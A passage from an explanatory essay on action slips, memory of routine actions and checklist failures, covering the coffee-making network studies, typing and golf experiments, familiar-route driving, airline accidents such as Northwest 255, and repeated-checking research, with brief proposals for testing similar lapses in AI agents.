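He turns off for the fish store only if x is below x*. If he had practised both routes equally, the logarithm would be zero and x* would lie halfway between the two plans. With 95 drives home and 5 to the fish store, the logarithm is about 2.94 and x* moves towards 0, so a smaller error in x is enough to send him home without the fish.

| Noise (σ) | Misses the fish store (95:5) | Makes an unwanted detour (95:5) | Either error (50:50) |
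|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.4 | 47% | 0.8% | 11% |

On the shared road before the junction, the noise has no visible effect, because both plans call for the same driving. At a noise level of 0.3, he would still be right about 98% of the time, with about 1.6 errors in 100 drives. About 1.1 of those errors would be missed visits to the fish store, although he needed to go there only five times. Somebody who looked only at the total would not see that he missed about one in five of those visits.

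Botvinick and Plaut's network behaved in a similar way to this formula, although they did not build the formula into it. They kept the scene fixed at the end of the sugar subtask and gradually moved the hidden pattern from the tea version towards the coffee version. The more the network had been trained on tea, the further the pattern had to move before the network produced the action for coffee.

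Norman may have decided to buy fish only on the day of his drive, whereas the network learns each variant through long practice and has no way to learn a new plan quickly. The network therefore explains how a common routine displaces a rare one better than it explains why somebody fails to carry out a one-off request, such as the developer's instruction to ask before publishing this time.

### The dispute with Cooper and Shallice

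Cooper and Shallice published a model of coffee making in 2000, based on contention scheduling. It has a separate unit for each schema, arranged in a hierarchy from making coffee down to picking up a spoon. Goals control how activity passes down the hierarchy, so that a schema becomes available once the steps before it are complete. The model produced many of the slips healthy people make and many of the errors patients make.

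Botvinick and Plaut objected that the schema model needed a different fault for each kind of slip. Omissions came from weakening the influence of higher schemas on lower ones, and repetitions from weakening the inhibition between competing schemas. Without extra mechanisms, the model never repeated a subtask after doing something else in between. It also failed to reproduce the finding that omissions make up a larger share of errors in more impaired patients.

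They also asked how a hierarchy of schemas would handle variations on a routine. Their example was a waiter whose three regular customers take no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls. A single schema for adding sugar cannot specify the amount, while separate schemas don't capture how much the versions have in common. A retrained version of the network made all three drinks without error, using similar patterns of hidden-unit activity for the steps the drinks shared.

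Cooper and Shallice published a detailed critique of the network in 2006. Botvinick and Plaut replied in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* (2006) that the critique mistook superficial details of the implementation for flaws in the theory and underestimated what recurrent networks can compute. Cooper and Shallice rejected this reply in *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed* (2006). They objected to several of the changes Botvinick and Plaut had made in response to the critique, and noted that the pair had not considered how those changes might interact. They also returned to the importance of goals and to how the training set influences both correct behaviour and errors.

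Under heavy noise, the network increasingly picked things up, put them down and looked around, much as severely impaired patients toy with objects. Botvinick and Plaut traced this to the wide range of scenes in which those actions appeared during training, including single-step examples they had added themselves. Part of the resemblance to patients therefore depends on the researchers' assumptions about what else to include in the training set. But they also made a testable prediction that patients and distracted people should favour such all-purpose actions.

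More important for oversight, the network has no separate record of the intended drink, so it doesn't check its actions against an intention. Norman and Reason both thought that people need to pay special attention at a branch point, and that they slip there when they don't. In Botvinick and Plaut's account, a person can arrive at the branch point already carrying the wrong information. An interruption should do most harm just before the branch point if people slip because they miss a check, but earlier, in the middle of the preceding subtask, if they slip because the context has decayed.

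### Fifty cups of coffee

Botvinick and Bylsma tested this in an experiment published in 2005. They asked 22 students to make 50 cups of instant coffee each in a session of about an hour, and four came back for a second session. The students always added the coffee first. They chose whether to add cream or sugar next, but they had to vary the order from cup to cup, so they needed to remember what each cup already contained.

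On 80% of the cups, the experimenter called "Freeze!" and held up a card with a subtraction problem in dollars and cents. The student put everything down, said the answer, wrote it on a sheet of paper and returned to the coffee. Half of the planned interruptions came in the middle of a subtask, just after the student had poured in the cream or sugar, and half came at the end, just after the student had stirred it in.

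The researchers then watched what the student reached for at the next branch point. They counted an error if the student reached for an ingredient that was already in the cup, or for the cup when an ingredient was missing. They counted the error even if the student noticed and pulled back.

| Interruption | Cups | Errors at the branch point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 0 |
| Middle of the subtask | 492 | 19 (about 4%) |
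| End of the subtask | 471 | 4 (under 1%) |

Students made more errors after interruptions in the middle, as Botvinick and Plaut had predicted from the network. Errors occurred in 13 of the 26 sessions, and in 11 of those the error rate was higher after these interruptions. Some students forgot to stir after an interruption, or stirred twice, which might have led to further errors. The difference remained when the researchers excluded those cups.

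The result counts against the idea that these slips come mainly from a missed check, but doesn't rule it out. A student who returned after stirring had nothing half-finished and had to work out what came next, which may have prompted a deliberate look back, whereas one who returned after pouring could stir and carry on to the next ingredient without stopping to think. If so, an interruption at the end of a subtask helps prevent slips by making people check.

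The students made only 23 errors, all in a single task. In five, the student stopped or redirected the reach, and Botvinick and Bylsma accepted that some form of monitoring may have been responsible. Seventeen errors came in the first half of a session and six in the second, so an hour of repetition did not make students more prone to slips. They may have become better at handling the interruptions.

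Much shorter interruptions can also cause errors. Memory Key's *Even tiny interruptions can double or treble work errors* (2013) describes a study in which 300 people carried out steps on a computer in a fixed order. A three-second interruption doubled the rate of sequence errors, and a four-second one tripled it.

### When one step fits two routines

People can lose their place in a task even when nothing interrupts them. Roca and colleagues describe a healthy 70-year-old lawyer who spent a minute naming words beginning with "p" and was then asked to name animals. After about half a minute, she named an animal that began with "p" and went back to listing "p" words that were not animals. Three patients in the same project made similar errors.

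Roca and colleagues then tried to produce the effect in 101 healthy volunteers. The volunteers heard short lists of digits, or of digits and letters, and repeated them according to a rule that changed between blocks. For example, they repeated the digits forwards in one block and backwards in the next. A list such as 2-8-8-2 has the same answer under both rules. The researchers placed such lists throughout each block and looked at how volunteers responded to the list that came next.

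Overall, people made more errors on the list after an ambiguous one than on ordinary lists. The difference was clear when they repeated mixed letters and digits backwards, but not reliable when they sorted them into order. The errors did not always follow the old rule, so an ambiguous step seems to disturb performance more generally, besides making people slip back into the old routine.

A change of goal can have a similar effect. *Inducing Slips of Action* reports that people who had learned a movement routine slipped most often when the goal of the movement changed. How often they slipped also predicted how often they had attention failures in daily life, which suggests that laboratory and everyday slips have something in common.

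### Brain activity before a lapse

In the same study, people's slips predicted their scores on the sustained attention task that Datta and colleagues used. In that task, the weaker P300 that preceded errors came a little over a second before the 3 appeared. Both this weakening and the drift in the coffee network occurred while every action was still correct.

Datta and colleagues measured the P300 relative to an earlier wave, the P200, to allow for differences in signal strength between people. The ratio averaged 0.92 before errors and 1.28 before successes. The P200, which they took to reflect perception of the digit, was almost the same in both cases, so the change seems to have come after the early stages of seeing the digit.

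People with a lower ratio across the whole task also tended to make more errors, with a correlation of −0.46. The 12 volunteers with the lowest ratios failed to hold back on 47% of the 3s, compared with 32.5% for the other 13. These measurements are averages over many digits (at least 80 for each person before errors), so they do not show that a single reading could be used to predict a single lapse.

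They also cannot show what went wrong. A volunteer might have remembered the rule about the 3 but stopped preparing for it, or the rule might have become less active in memory. Either would fit a failure that begins before the branch point. The coffee experiment gives better evidence about the cause because the researchers controlled when the disturbance happened.

### Where failures should cluster

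For people, this research predicts that failures will cluster at branch points where a rare variant of a task departs from the common routine, especially after an interruption. The interruption may come well before the branch point, during steps the person then completes correctly. Botvinick and Bylsma's result suggests that interrupting someone between subtasks is safer than interrupting them in the middle of one. Someone who has to resume partway through a subtask should recall how this task differs from the usual routine, as well as the next step.

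The prediction for agents is an inference, and agents keep context differently from the coffee network. The network keeps its context only in the hidden layer, which changes at every step. An agent receives its written history again with each request, so a brief interruption doesn't by itself remove an instruction. Compaction can remove one, so it is a closer parallel to noise in the hidden layer.

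Researchers could test the effect of interruption separately from that of compaction by giving an agent a common routine with one rare exception and keeping the instruction about the exception in the context window throughout. They would interrupt some runs with an unrelated question, either midway through a subtask or between subtasks, and leave other runs uninterrupted for comparison. If the agent missed the exception more often after interruptions, especially those midway through a subtask, its errors would resemble those of people making coffee. Researchers would need to report errors on the exception separately, because the exception is rare and an agent could often miss it and still have a low overall error rate.

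## What typists and golfers notice and remember

Botvinick and Bylsma could not tell whether students who stopped partway through a wrong reach in the coffee experiment knew what they were correcting. Typing is a better way to study this question, because a computer can time every keystroke and change what the typist sees.

### When the screen shows a different word

Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump used both in a series of experiments that Medical Xpress (2010) describes. Skilled typists copied words from a screen. Sometimes a program corrected a typist's error before displaying the word, and sometimes it inserted an error into a word the typist had typed correctly. The researchers asked the typists whether they had made errors. They also measured typing speed, because people usually slow down just after hitting a wrong key.

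| What the typist typed | What the screen showed | What the typist usually reported | Typing speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error | The error | An error | Slower |
| An error | A correct word | No error | Slower |
| A correct word | An error | An error | No slowing |

The typists judged their accuracy by what appeared on the screen, so they took credit for the program's corrections and blame for its errors. Their typing speed, however, depended on the keys they had actually pressed. Logan told Medical Xpress that "the hands know" about an error even when the mind does not. In other words, some process involved in moving the fingers responds to errors that the typist does not report.

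Trusting the screen is normally sensible. *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* reports that typists, including those who type with all ten fingers, use the screen more than any other source to detect errors. They can't detect some errors without it, and it shows them what kind of error has occurred. The typists in the experiment went wrong only because the program had broken the usual link between the keys and the screen.

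Typists miss many errors without any such trick. *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* analyses 14,841 typing errors from two data sets. In one set, typists reported 69% of their errors and tried to correct 29%. In the other, they reported 68% and tried to correct 37%. The paper concludes that they corrected some errors without being aware of them. Such corrections are stronger evidence of unconscious error detection than slowing is, because a correction is aimed at a particular error, whereas slowing could be an after-effect of whatever disturbed the typing.

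The same data give some reason to take that possibility seriously. Typists took an average of 392 milliseconds to press the first key of a word they mistyped, compared with 318 for a word they typed correctly. So typing was already slower at the start of many of the mistyped words, much as the P300 in Datta and colleagues' task was already weaker before a lapse.

### One loop for words and one for keystrokes

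Logan and Crump explain their results with two control loops, each of which acts, checks the result and adjusts. The outer loop takes in the text, passes each word to the inner loop and checks what appears on the screen. The inner loop turns the word into keystrokes and checks them by the feel of the fingers and keys.

Suppose a typist means to type "table" and hits a wrong key, but the program displays "table" anyway. The inner loop detects a mismatch, and typing slows. The outer loop finds the intended word on the screen and detects no error. When the researchers ask about errors, the typist's answer is based only on what the outer loop detected.

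The outer loop also seems to lack much of the detail that the inner loop uses. In *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), skilled typists judged the direction from one letter to another on a standard keyboard. Those who had to imagine the keyboard were slower and less accurate than those who could look at it. They also did worse than those who typed the two letters before answering.

Logan and Crump had already tested what happens when typists attend to their hands. In an experiment published in 2009, they told skilled typists to type only the letters that belonged to one hand. The typists slowed markedly and made more errors. The task did not disrupt typists in this way when colours marked the same letters, so leaving out letters was not the main problem. On the two-loop account, choosing letters according to which hand types them forces the outer loop to monitor the inner loop,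 and it has to slow the inner loop down to do so.

Describing a movement can similarly impair performance. Flegal and Anderson asked 80 golfers to learn a putt, then either describe what they had learned or do something unrelated for a few minutes. According to The University Record's *Overthinking and motor skills*, the more skilled golfers then needed twice as many attempts to sink the putt if they had described it. Describing the putt helped less skilled golfers.

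### What golfers remember of a putt

Typists can misreport a word they have just typed. Experiments with golfers provide evidence about how people recall a practised action. Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr published the main ones in 2001, and *An Analysis of Expertise-Induced Amnesia* (Barr, 2024) describes them in detail.

In the first experiment, members of a college golf team (the experts) and students who had never played (the novices) made 70 putts from one spot to a target 1.5 metres away. During the task, they twice wrote a general account of the steps in a good putt. After the final putt, they described that putt. The experts wrote longer general accounts than the novices but shorter descriptions of the last putt. The experts' descriptions were also shorter than their own general accounts. On average, the novices mentioned roughly two more steps about the mechanics of the stroke, such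 as the grip or the swing.

Beilock and Carr called this expertise-induced amnesia. Their explanation starts from the well-supported finding that people are worse at recalling and recognising an event if their attention was divided while it was happening. A novice has to attend to each part of the stroke and so forms a memory of it, while a practised golfer attends to them much less and has little to recall afterwards, despite knowing more about putting.

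The second experiment tested this with an altered putter that had an S-shaped shaft and randomly attached weights, and the golfers now putted from nine different spots. With a normal putter, the experts again described less than the novices, but with the altered one they did not. The altered putter disrupted the experts' usual movements, so they presumably had to attend to the stroke again. This is good evidence against the idea that the experts simply had poor memories or disliked writing.

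In a later experiment from the same laboratory, golfers listened for words while putting. The experienced golfers putted as accurately as they did without the extra task. Afterwards, they recognised more of the words than the novices did but remembered less about particular putts. They seem to have needed only part of their attention for putting and to have given the rest to the words.

The written descriptions are a weaker part of the evidence. In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson point out that Beilock and Carr asked golfers to describe the putt so that a friend could repeat it. That request invites an explanation, which a golfer may supply from general knowledge. Experts who have already written out the steps twice may also see little reason to repeat them, while using an unusual putter gives anyone something new to describe.

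According to Barr, the philosophers Høffding and Montero also object that Beilock and Carr grouped people by skill without measuring how automatic each person's putting was. Beilock and Carr therefore showed that experts described less, but they assumed that expert putting was automatic. Høffding (2018), in *Expertise, mind wandering, and amnesia*, goes further and argues that the concept of automaticity explains little because it treats thinking and acting as opposites.

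Remembering a chess move is different from remembering how one chose it. After a speed tournament in 1970, Bobby Fischer recalled the moves of his 22 games, more than 1,000 in all. This looks like a counterexample to expertise-induced amnesia, but it shows only the first kind of memory. Barr tested the second kind by asking 30 club players to describe the thinking behind particular moves, and scored how many of four standard phases of thought each description contained. He concluded that expertise-induced amnesia occurs in chess too. The result needs repeating, because the experiment divided the players by two skill levels and three playing conditions, leaving an average of only five people in each combination.

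### Driving a familiar road

Golfers in these experiments had little to watch for besides the ball and the target, but a driver who has stopped paying attention can miss something that matters. In *Does Familiarity breed inattention?*, Charlton and Starkey (2012) paid 29 people to drive the same simulated road in up to 20 sessions over three months. They asked the drivers to sound the horn and name aloud anything interesting, unusual or hazardous, and to report every Volkswagen Beetle. Each drive included one Beetle.

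By the fifth or sixth session, drivers were saying unprompted that they were "zoning out" or "going on autopilot". Yet they became better at spotting the Beetles. On average, they reported one from about 44 metres away by the fifth session and from nearly 200 metres away on the second drive of the tenth. In three sessions, the researchers changed parts of the road without warning.

| Change to the road | Noticed in session 3 | Noticed in session 12 | Noticed in session 19 |
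|---|---|---|---|
| Centre line removed | 83% | 88% | 92% |
| Edge line removed | 48% | 69% | 83% |
| Police car added | 62% | 69% | 63% |
| New warning sign added | 41% | 35% | 21% |
| Large farm silo removed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Practice made drivers more likely to notice when the lines they used for steering were missing, and less likely to notice new signs. The sign was different each time, so the decline across sessions could partly reflect the signs themselves. Comparing two groups on the same sign is a firmer test. Of 30 people who drove the road in a single session, 63% reported the sign, compared with 21% of the practised drivers in session 19. But the practised drivers reported the police car more often, at about 63% compared with 34% of the comparison group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

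Charlton and Starkey explain the pattern with two processes, a conscious one that deliberately attends to driving and an unconscious one that compares the scene with earlier drives. The unconscious process can drive alone as long as the scene matches. This comparison would not help Norman's driver remember the fish he meant to buy, because his drive home matches all his earlier drives home and differs only from what he meant to do today.

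The drivers' feeling of being on autopilot depended on the scenery. When the researchers kept every bend and slope but replaced the landmarks and landscape, drivers rated the road at least as hard as they had in their first session. Like the altered putter, the new scenery made a practised task demand effort again.

*Route familiarity breeds inattention* (2013) describes a simulator study in which drivers followed a vehicle that braked at random places. It concludes that knowing the route impaired driving, possibly because drivers' minds wandered more.

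People may remember a road well and still miss a change to it. Charlton and Starkey cite an experiment by Martens and Fox (2007) in which five days of practice improved drivers' memory of the traffic signs along a route. On the last day, the researchers replaced a sign giving drivers priority with a yield sign, and practised drivers were less accurate at recognising the changed sign.

### Forgetting an action and being unaware of it

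Many drivers have arrived somewhere with no memory of part of the journey. They may still have been aware of the road at the time. A driver may see a junction without storing a lasting memory of it, just as someone can be fully aware of a phone number while dialling it and forget it a minute later. The memory may also exist but not come to mind without a reminder, or the driver may remember the junction but think it too dull to mention.

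Two studies of golfers suggest that people leave many of their thoughts out of later accounts. Arsal and colleagues had skilled golfers think aloud while putting, and they voiced about six relevant thoughts per putt. Toner and Moran (2011) instead waited until golfers of similar ability had finished ten putts in silence, then asked what they had been thinking about. Eighteen golfers reported 39 thoughts, or about two each. The tasks differed, and the golfers in the silent study had repeated the same putt many times, so forgetting may not account for the whole gap. Still, the number of thoughts people recall is a poor measure of how many they had.

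To test awareness of a movement, researchers have to ask about it during the action. Human Kinetics describes a baseball simulation in which Gray (2004) played a tone to expert batters and asked them to judge whether the bat was moving up or down. Because the question was about the present movement, forgetting is an unlikely explanation for a wrong answer. Gray predicted that the batters would make more errors in these judgements when batting well than when in a slump, because attention returns to the movement when performance is poor. Human Kinetics presents the study as evidence for this view.

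Charlton and Starkey's drivers also reported things as they happened. A driver who named a Beetle aloud at 200 metres was aware of it, even if they described driving on "autopilot". Silence is harder to interpret, because a driver on the nineteenth visit may have seen a new sign without finding it interesting enough to sound the horn. The detection rates may therefore understate what people saw. Neither measure shows how much of the drive people would have remembered that evening.

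### Whether experts stop attending

A long tradition holds that experts perform best without thinking about what they are doing. *The Roles of Intuition & Reflection in Skill & Expertise* quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who wrote in 1986 that skilled people handle what used to be problems without "analytic reflection". Expertise-induced amnesia seems to support this view, as does the finding that experts perform worse when they attend to their hands.

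The philosopher Barbara Montero disagrees, arguing in her book *Thought in Action* that thought and effort are central to expert performance. Much of the support for this comes from experts' own accounts, and a review of the book in Times Higher Education objects that nobody, not even the performer, can check them. The objection applies equally to experts who say they were not thinking at all.

In *Cognition in Skilled Action* (2016), Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain propose that automatic processes handle the stable parts of an action, while deliberate control handles strategy and adapts the action to the situation. They call this meshed control. For example, a driver may brake without thinking about the pedal while working out what the traffic ahead will do. In a later paper, *Memory systems and the control of skilled action*, Christensen, Sutton and Bicknell argue that most skills never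 become fully automatic. If so, the kind of memory people can put into words should also contribute to skilled action.

A field study of mountain biking supports part of this. In *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning*, Christensen and Bicknell followed a learner who was coping with major changes in technique and equipment. They argue that the rider's adjustments were too large for automatic mechanisms alone, but faster than the classical theories allow for deliberate thought. The study shows that people can solve problems quickly in the middle of an action, but because it followed a learner on new equipment, it is weak evidence about what experts do in familiar conditions.

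Arsal and colleagues tested more directly whether expertise removes thought from putting. They compared 26 golfers with an average handicap of 4 and 26 with an average handicap of 23. When thinking aloud, the better golfers voiced more relevant thoughts per putt (6.0 against 4.1), the opposite of what we would expect if expertise removed thought. Doubling the distance to about two metres raised the number in both groups, especially among the better golfers. Thinking aloud did not make either group less accurate.

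Most of the extra thoughts were about strategy for the putt as a whole, though, such as judging the distance or planning the path of the ball. The better golfers voiced about twice as many of these thoughts. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many thoughts they voiced about mechanics, and both averaged less than one per putt. The better golfers also had less to say when they repeated a putt from the same spot. These results fit meshed control well and are compatible with Beilock and Carr's finding that experts described fewer mechanical steps.

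The golfers talked from the moment they picked up the ball until they hit it, typically about 20 seconds, and the stroke took up only a small part of that time. The study therefore shows that experts think carefully before the stroke, which few defenders of automaticity would deny, but it provides much less evidence about the stroke itself.

Experiments on interference are similarly divided. Experienced golfers putt worse when researchers tell them to monitor one component of the stroke. But Toner and Moran found no loss of accuracy when expert golfers chose which flaw in their technique to correct. Attention may harm performance mainly when it is on a part of the movement that did not need it. In a better test, researchers would interrupt experts at random during the action and ask about both the movement and the plan. Gray did this for the movement alone.

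In *Do we reflect while performing skillful actions?*, Bermúdez takes a middle position. He accepts that the details of a movement can run automatically, but argues that the person must keep the goal active throughout so that it can direct attention. On this view, Norman's driver misses the fish store because he does not keep that goal active, even though his driving skill is intact.

The two sides disagree less about everyday routines than their dispute suggests. In Ericsson's theory, which Arsal and colleagues defend, experts resist automaticity because they want to keep improving, but people let their attention go in tasks such as tying shoelaces or cycling to work, where they only need to be good enough. Approving an agent's hundredth routine command is probably more like cycling to work than playing in a golf tournament.

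### Thin accounts and unreported errors

The first prediction from this research is that people will later give few details of routine steps and will fill the gaps with how the task usually goes. Bermúdez gives an example from cricket. Expert batters describe the rule their coaches taught them, which is to keep their eyes on the ball, and believe they follow it. Eye tracking shows that their gaze actually jumps ahead to where they expect the ball to bounce, and that better players make this jump sooner.

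Such an account will usually be right, because most occasions are ordinary. It will mislead most when a step was unusual, which is also when somebody is most likely to ask about it. An investigator should ask for details that could only have come from that occasion and compare them with a record made at the time.

The second prediction is that people may show signs of an error even when they report none. In typing, these signs are slower keystrokes and corrections that the typist does not mention. A supervisor who relies only on what people say they noticed will miss them. A pause or change of pace is only a reason to look more closely, since people also slow down for harder words and longer putts.

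Applying either prediction to agents is an inference. Unlike a golfer recalling a putt, an agent can reread its earlier steps if they are still in its context window, so a thin or formulaic report would need an explanation other than inattention during the work. Researchers can test the first prediction by comparing agents' final reports with their logs, and the second by looking inside the model for error signals that never appear in its text.

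## Cockpit checklists that stop catching errors

Pilots set dozens of controls before every flight, and they could miss or misremember a routine step as easily as a typist or a golfer. They first set the controls from memory, in a fixed order called a flow. To catch such mistakes, airlines then have one pilot read a checklist aloud while the other looks at each control and states its position. For example, the answer to "landing gear" is "down, three green", because three green lights show that the wheels have locked.

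Degani and Wiener, in *Cockpit Checklists* (1993), describe two safeguards in this procedure. Pilots use the checklist to recheck work already done, and each pilot watches the other. Crews lose the first safeguard if they skip the flow and instead do each item as they read it from the checklist.

A check is most useful when its failures are unrelated to those of the step it checks. Suppose a pilot forgets to set a switch on one flight in 1,000, and the check misses a wrong switch one time in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, both happen on one flight in 100,000. But if the pilot answers the check while still believing the switch is set, the check might miss the error half the time, and both failures would then happen on one flight in 2,000.

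### Northwest 255

On the evening of 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255 took off from Detroit without extending its flaps and slats, the wing panels that give more lift at low speed. The aircraft hit a light pole 14 seconds after leaving the ground, and the crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. In its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crew's actions, largely from the cockpit voice recorder.

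The first officer normally extended the flaps soon after the aircraft began to taxi. At that point on this flight, he had to listen to a new recording of airport information because the takeoff direction had just changed. The controller gave him a new radio frequency, but he didn't repeat it back or tune to it. The captain then asked whether they could use the newly assigned runway, the shortest of the three, and the first officer looked up the weight limits in a manual. The captain also missed a turn, although he had flown to and from Detroit many times.

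Flaps were the first item on the taxi checklist, and both pilots had to check them and state the setting. The captain never called for this checklist, and the first officer never asked whether he was ready for it. The recorder picked up remarks about two later items, the takeoff speeds and the trim, but nobody replied to either. When the takeoff began, the crew could not engage the automatic throttle because they had missed another item on the same checklist. They fixed that within 17 seconds and continued the takeoff.

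An alarm should have sounded, but it had no electrical power, for reasons the NTSB could not determine. Before the engines were started, a checklist item had required both pilots to inspect the circuit breakers, including the one for this alarm. The first officer finished his inspection within two seconds. A longer look might not have helped, since the breaker could have failed later or without any visible sign.

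The NTSB could not establish why the first officer left the flaps retracted, but it suggested that habit had kept him from noticing the omission. He always extended them early in the taxi, so once the aircraft was well past that point, he may have believed he had done it. The taxi checklist also lacked a clear cue. Closing the cabin door could prompt the checklist before engine start, and reaching the line at the runway could prompt the one before takeoff, but crews could run the taxi checklist at any time while taxiing. They usually finished it in the first minute or two. By the time this crew had dealt with the runway and the missed turn, they would normally have completed it.

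For a while, the airline listed the flaps on both the taxi checklist and the before-takeoff checklist. It removed them from the before-takeoff checklist eight months before the accident. The crew properly completed three of the four items that remained on that checklist, so a flaps item there might have prevented the accident.

The Detroit crew skipped the check, but a year later in Dallas, the crew of Delta flight 1141 did it and still took off without flaps. Degani and Wiener recount that one pilot read out "flaps" and another gave the correct checklist response, "fifteen, fifteen, green light", in less than a second. That left little time to look at the handle, the dial and the light.

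### Sixty ordinary flights

Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, count 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that were mainly due to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist. But accidents are a biased sample, because they exclude the flights where a check worked and prevented an accident.

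Dismukes and Berman studied ordinary flights for *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010). Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 flights at three airlines and noted every departure from written procedure, however minor. He recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight: 194 involved checklists, 391 monitoring, and 314 operating the aircraft.

Of the deviations, 161 (18%) were caught and corrected. The rate was 35% for deviations in operating the aircraft, 14% for those in checklists and only 6% for those in monitoring. Captains caught 64, first officers 65, air traffic controllers 17 and Berman 11. Flight attendants and aircraft systems caught the other four. Captains caught 28% of the flying pilot's deviations when they were the monitoring pilot. First officers in the same role caught 12%, either because they noticed fewer or because they were reluctant to challenge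 a captain.

| Checklist deviation | Number | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Crew skipped the flow and used the checklist as a recipe | 48 | 1 |
| Pilot answered without looking | 43 | 7 |
| Pilot left out an item or did it incompletely or wrongly | 42 | 6 |
| Pilot started the checklist at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Pilot recited the checklist from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Pilot failed to start the checklist | 13 | 10 |

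Crews were best at catching checklists that nobody had started, perhaps because they noticed the silence. A checklist recited from memory sounds much like one read from the card. The low numbers may be partly because pilots noticed errors but didn't mention them. In simulator studies that Dismukes and Berman cite, pilots' most common reason for letting an error pass was that it seemed too minor to mention.

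Most checks on these flights went well. One airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, so Dismukes and Berman estimated that the error rate was probably well below 1%. On 31 flights they examined for consequences, 89% of the deviations had no visible effect. The study relied on a single observer, who used the direction of pilots' heads to judge where they were looking.

Pilots in their first year on an aircraft type or in a role made about as many deviations as the others. If repetition alone weakened checks, they should have made fewer. This is a weak test, though, because the airlines hired only experienced pilots.

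### How a second look fails

Dismukes and Berman did not interview the crews about their deviations, and they call their explanations "somewhat speculative". One explanation is that pilots look without seeing. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a pilot who glances over a panel with six switches and two rotary selectors. When the first officer reads out "Pressurization?", the pilot looks at one selector and answers "Set."

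In 2005, the crew of a Helios Airways flight from Cyprus missed a wrongly set pressurization control while preparing the aircraft, then missed it again on two checklists. The pilots passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died. Pilots have seen such a control set correctly on almost every earlier flight, so a brief glance may seem to confirm what they expect. According to Dismukes and Berman, the eyes need to rest on an item for at least 300 milliseconds to take in enough information.

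Pilots may also answer from memory. They have often set the control only moments earlier, but they can confuse this flight with an earlier one, perhaps on the same day. Some recite the whole checklist from memory because reading every line of a familiar list feels slow, especially when they are in a hurry. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes found memory failures in 75 of 1,299 randomly chosen aviation safety reports. They argue that such lapses come from how memory works in well-learned routines and do not indicate poor expertise.

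Pilots miss some checklist items because they are interrupted. In 1983, both engines of a Republic Airlines jet stopped at 35,000 feet over Utah because the wing tanks had run dry, although the centre tank still held enough fuel for the rest of the flight. The first officer had run the climb checklist alone, planning to pause partway through until the captain called for the flaps. After that call and a radio message, he went on with the list. He later wrote that he might have left the centre tank's fuel pumps off. The crew restarted the engines at 12,000 feet.

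Doing items out of sequence creates a similar risk. One crew in Denver reached the fuel item before anyone had fuelled the aircraft, so they postponed it and completed the rest of the checklist. About ten minutes after takeoff, they discovered that the aircraft still had not been fuelled. A paper checklist cannot remind a crew about a postponed item. But on the flights Berman observed, pilots also left out many items without any visible interruption.

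Lack of feedback may explain how checks deteriorate unnoticed. Because the control is nearly always set correctly, a careless check usually has the same result as a careful one. Pilots can let their checking slip for years without seeing any consequence.

A reliable alarm may make this worse. Pilots are supposed to call out when they are 1,000 feet from their assigned altitude, just before a chime sounds. About a third of the time on Berman's flights, they left out the call or made it only after the chime. Wiener told the NTSB hearing on the Detroit crash that the human and the machine had switched roles. The pilot was supposed to be the main safeguard but waited for the backup alarm and reacted to it.

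### Checking a stove twenty times

These observations cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effects of time pressure or distraction. Psychologists have isolated the effect of repetition in experiments meant to explain obsessive-compulsive disorder. People with the disorder often check something repeatedly and still doubt that they have checked it. Van den Hout and Kindt reported the original experiments in *Repeated checking causes memory distrust* (2003).

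Healthy volunteers used a computer mouse to turn on, turn off and check three of the six gas rings on a simulated stove. They then said which rings they had checked, and rated their confidence and how vivid and detailed the memory was. Half then kept checking different combinations of rings, while the other half did the same with simulated light bulbs. After 20 trials, everyone took the memory test on the stove again.

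Both groups remained good at remembering which rings they had just checked. But those who had kept checking the stove had much less vivid and detailed memories, and much less confidence in them. Van den Hout and Kindt propose that checking becomes automatic as the stove grows familiar, so people take in less of what they see and form a fainter memory that they trust less.

Later experiments support most of this. In *Repeated checking really does cause memory distrust*, 50 students checked either a real kitchen stove or a tap 19 times. As before, the stove group's memories became less vivid and detailed, and they had less confidence in them. A 2017 meta-analysis by van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues, *OCD-like checking in the lab*, combined 28 experiments. Repeatedly checking the same object lowered ratings of confidence, vividness and detail by about 0.9 standard deviations each, compared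 with checking something else. Accuracy fell much less, by about 0.34 standard deviations, and most of the individual experiments had not detected that decline.

*Further Evidence That Repeated Checking Leads to Reduced Memory Confidence* (2013), a study of 113 people, reports that repeatedly using an object, like repeatedly checking it, makes people distrust their memory of it.

Memory is therefore poor evidence that someone who has made the same check hundreds of times made the latest one carefully. But the stove volunteers became less sure of themselves, while the NTSB thought the Detroit crew believed they had finished their checklist. This may be because the rings changed from trial to trial, so the volunteers couldn't rely on what usually happened. Pilots extend the flaps before nearly every takeoff, so a pilot who only faintly remembers doing it today can assume it was done as usual.

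The stove experiments tested people's memory of a check. The results make it plausible that people take in less when they repeat a check, but no ring was left burning in the experiments, so they do not measure how many faults people overlook.

### Keeping a check useful

Degani and Wiener offer 11 guidelines for checklists, based on watching 42 crews, interviewing pilots and reading accident and incident reports. One is that pilots should state the value they see, such as "altimeters, 30.10", because a pilot can say "checked" or "set" without looking. This helps only if the pilot cannot guess the value. The Delta pilot did state values, but they were the ones he would have expected to see.

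Another guideline is to point at or touch each control, so that the hand guides the eye. For altitude settings, Dismukes and Berman recommend that one pilot point to the new number and the other confirm it aloud. Train drivers in Japan similarly point at a signal and say what it shows, a practice called pointing and calling. Its supporters often cite a large reduction in errors, but a short experiment cannot establish whether the gesture still directs attention after years of daily use.

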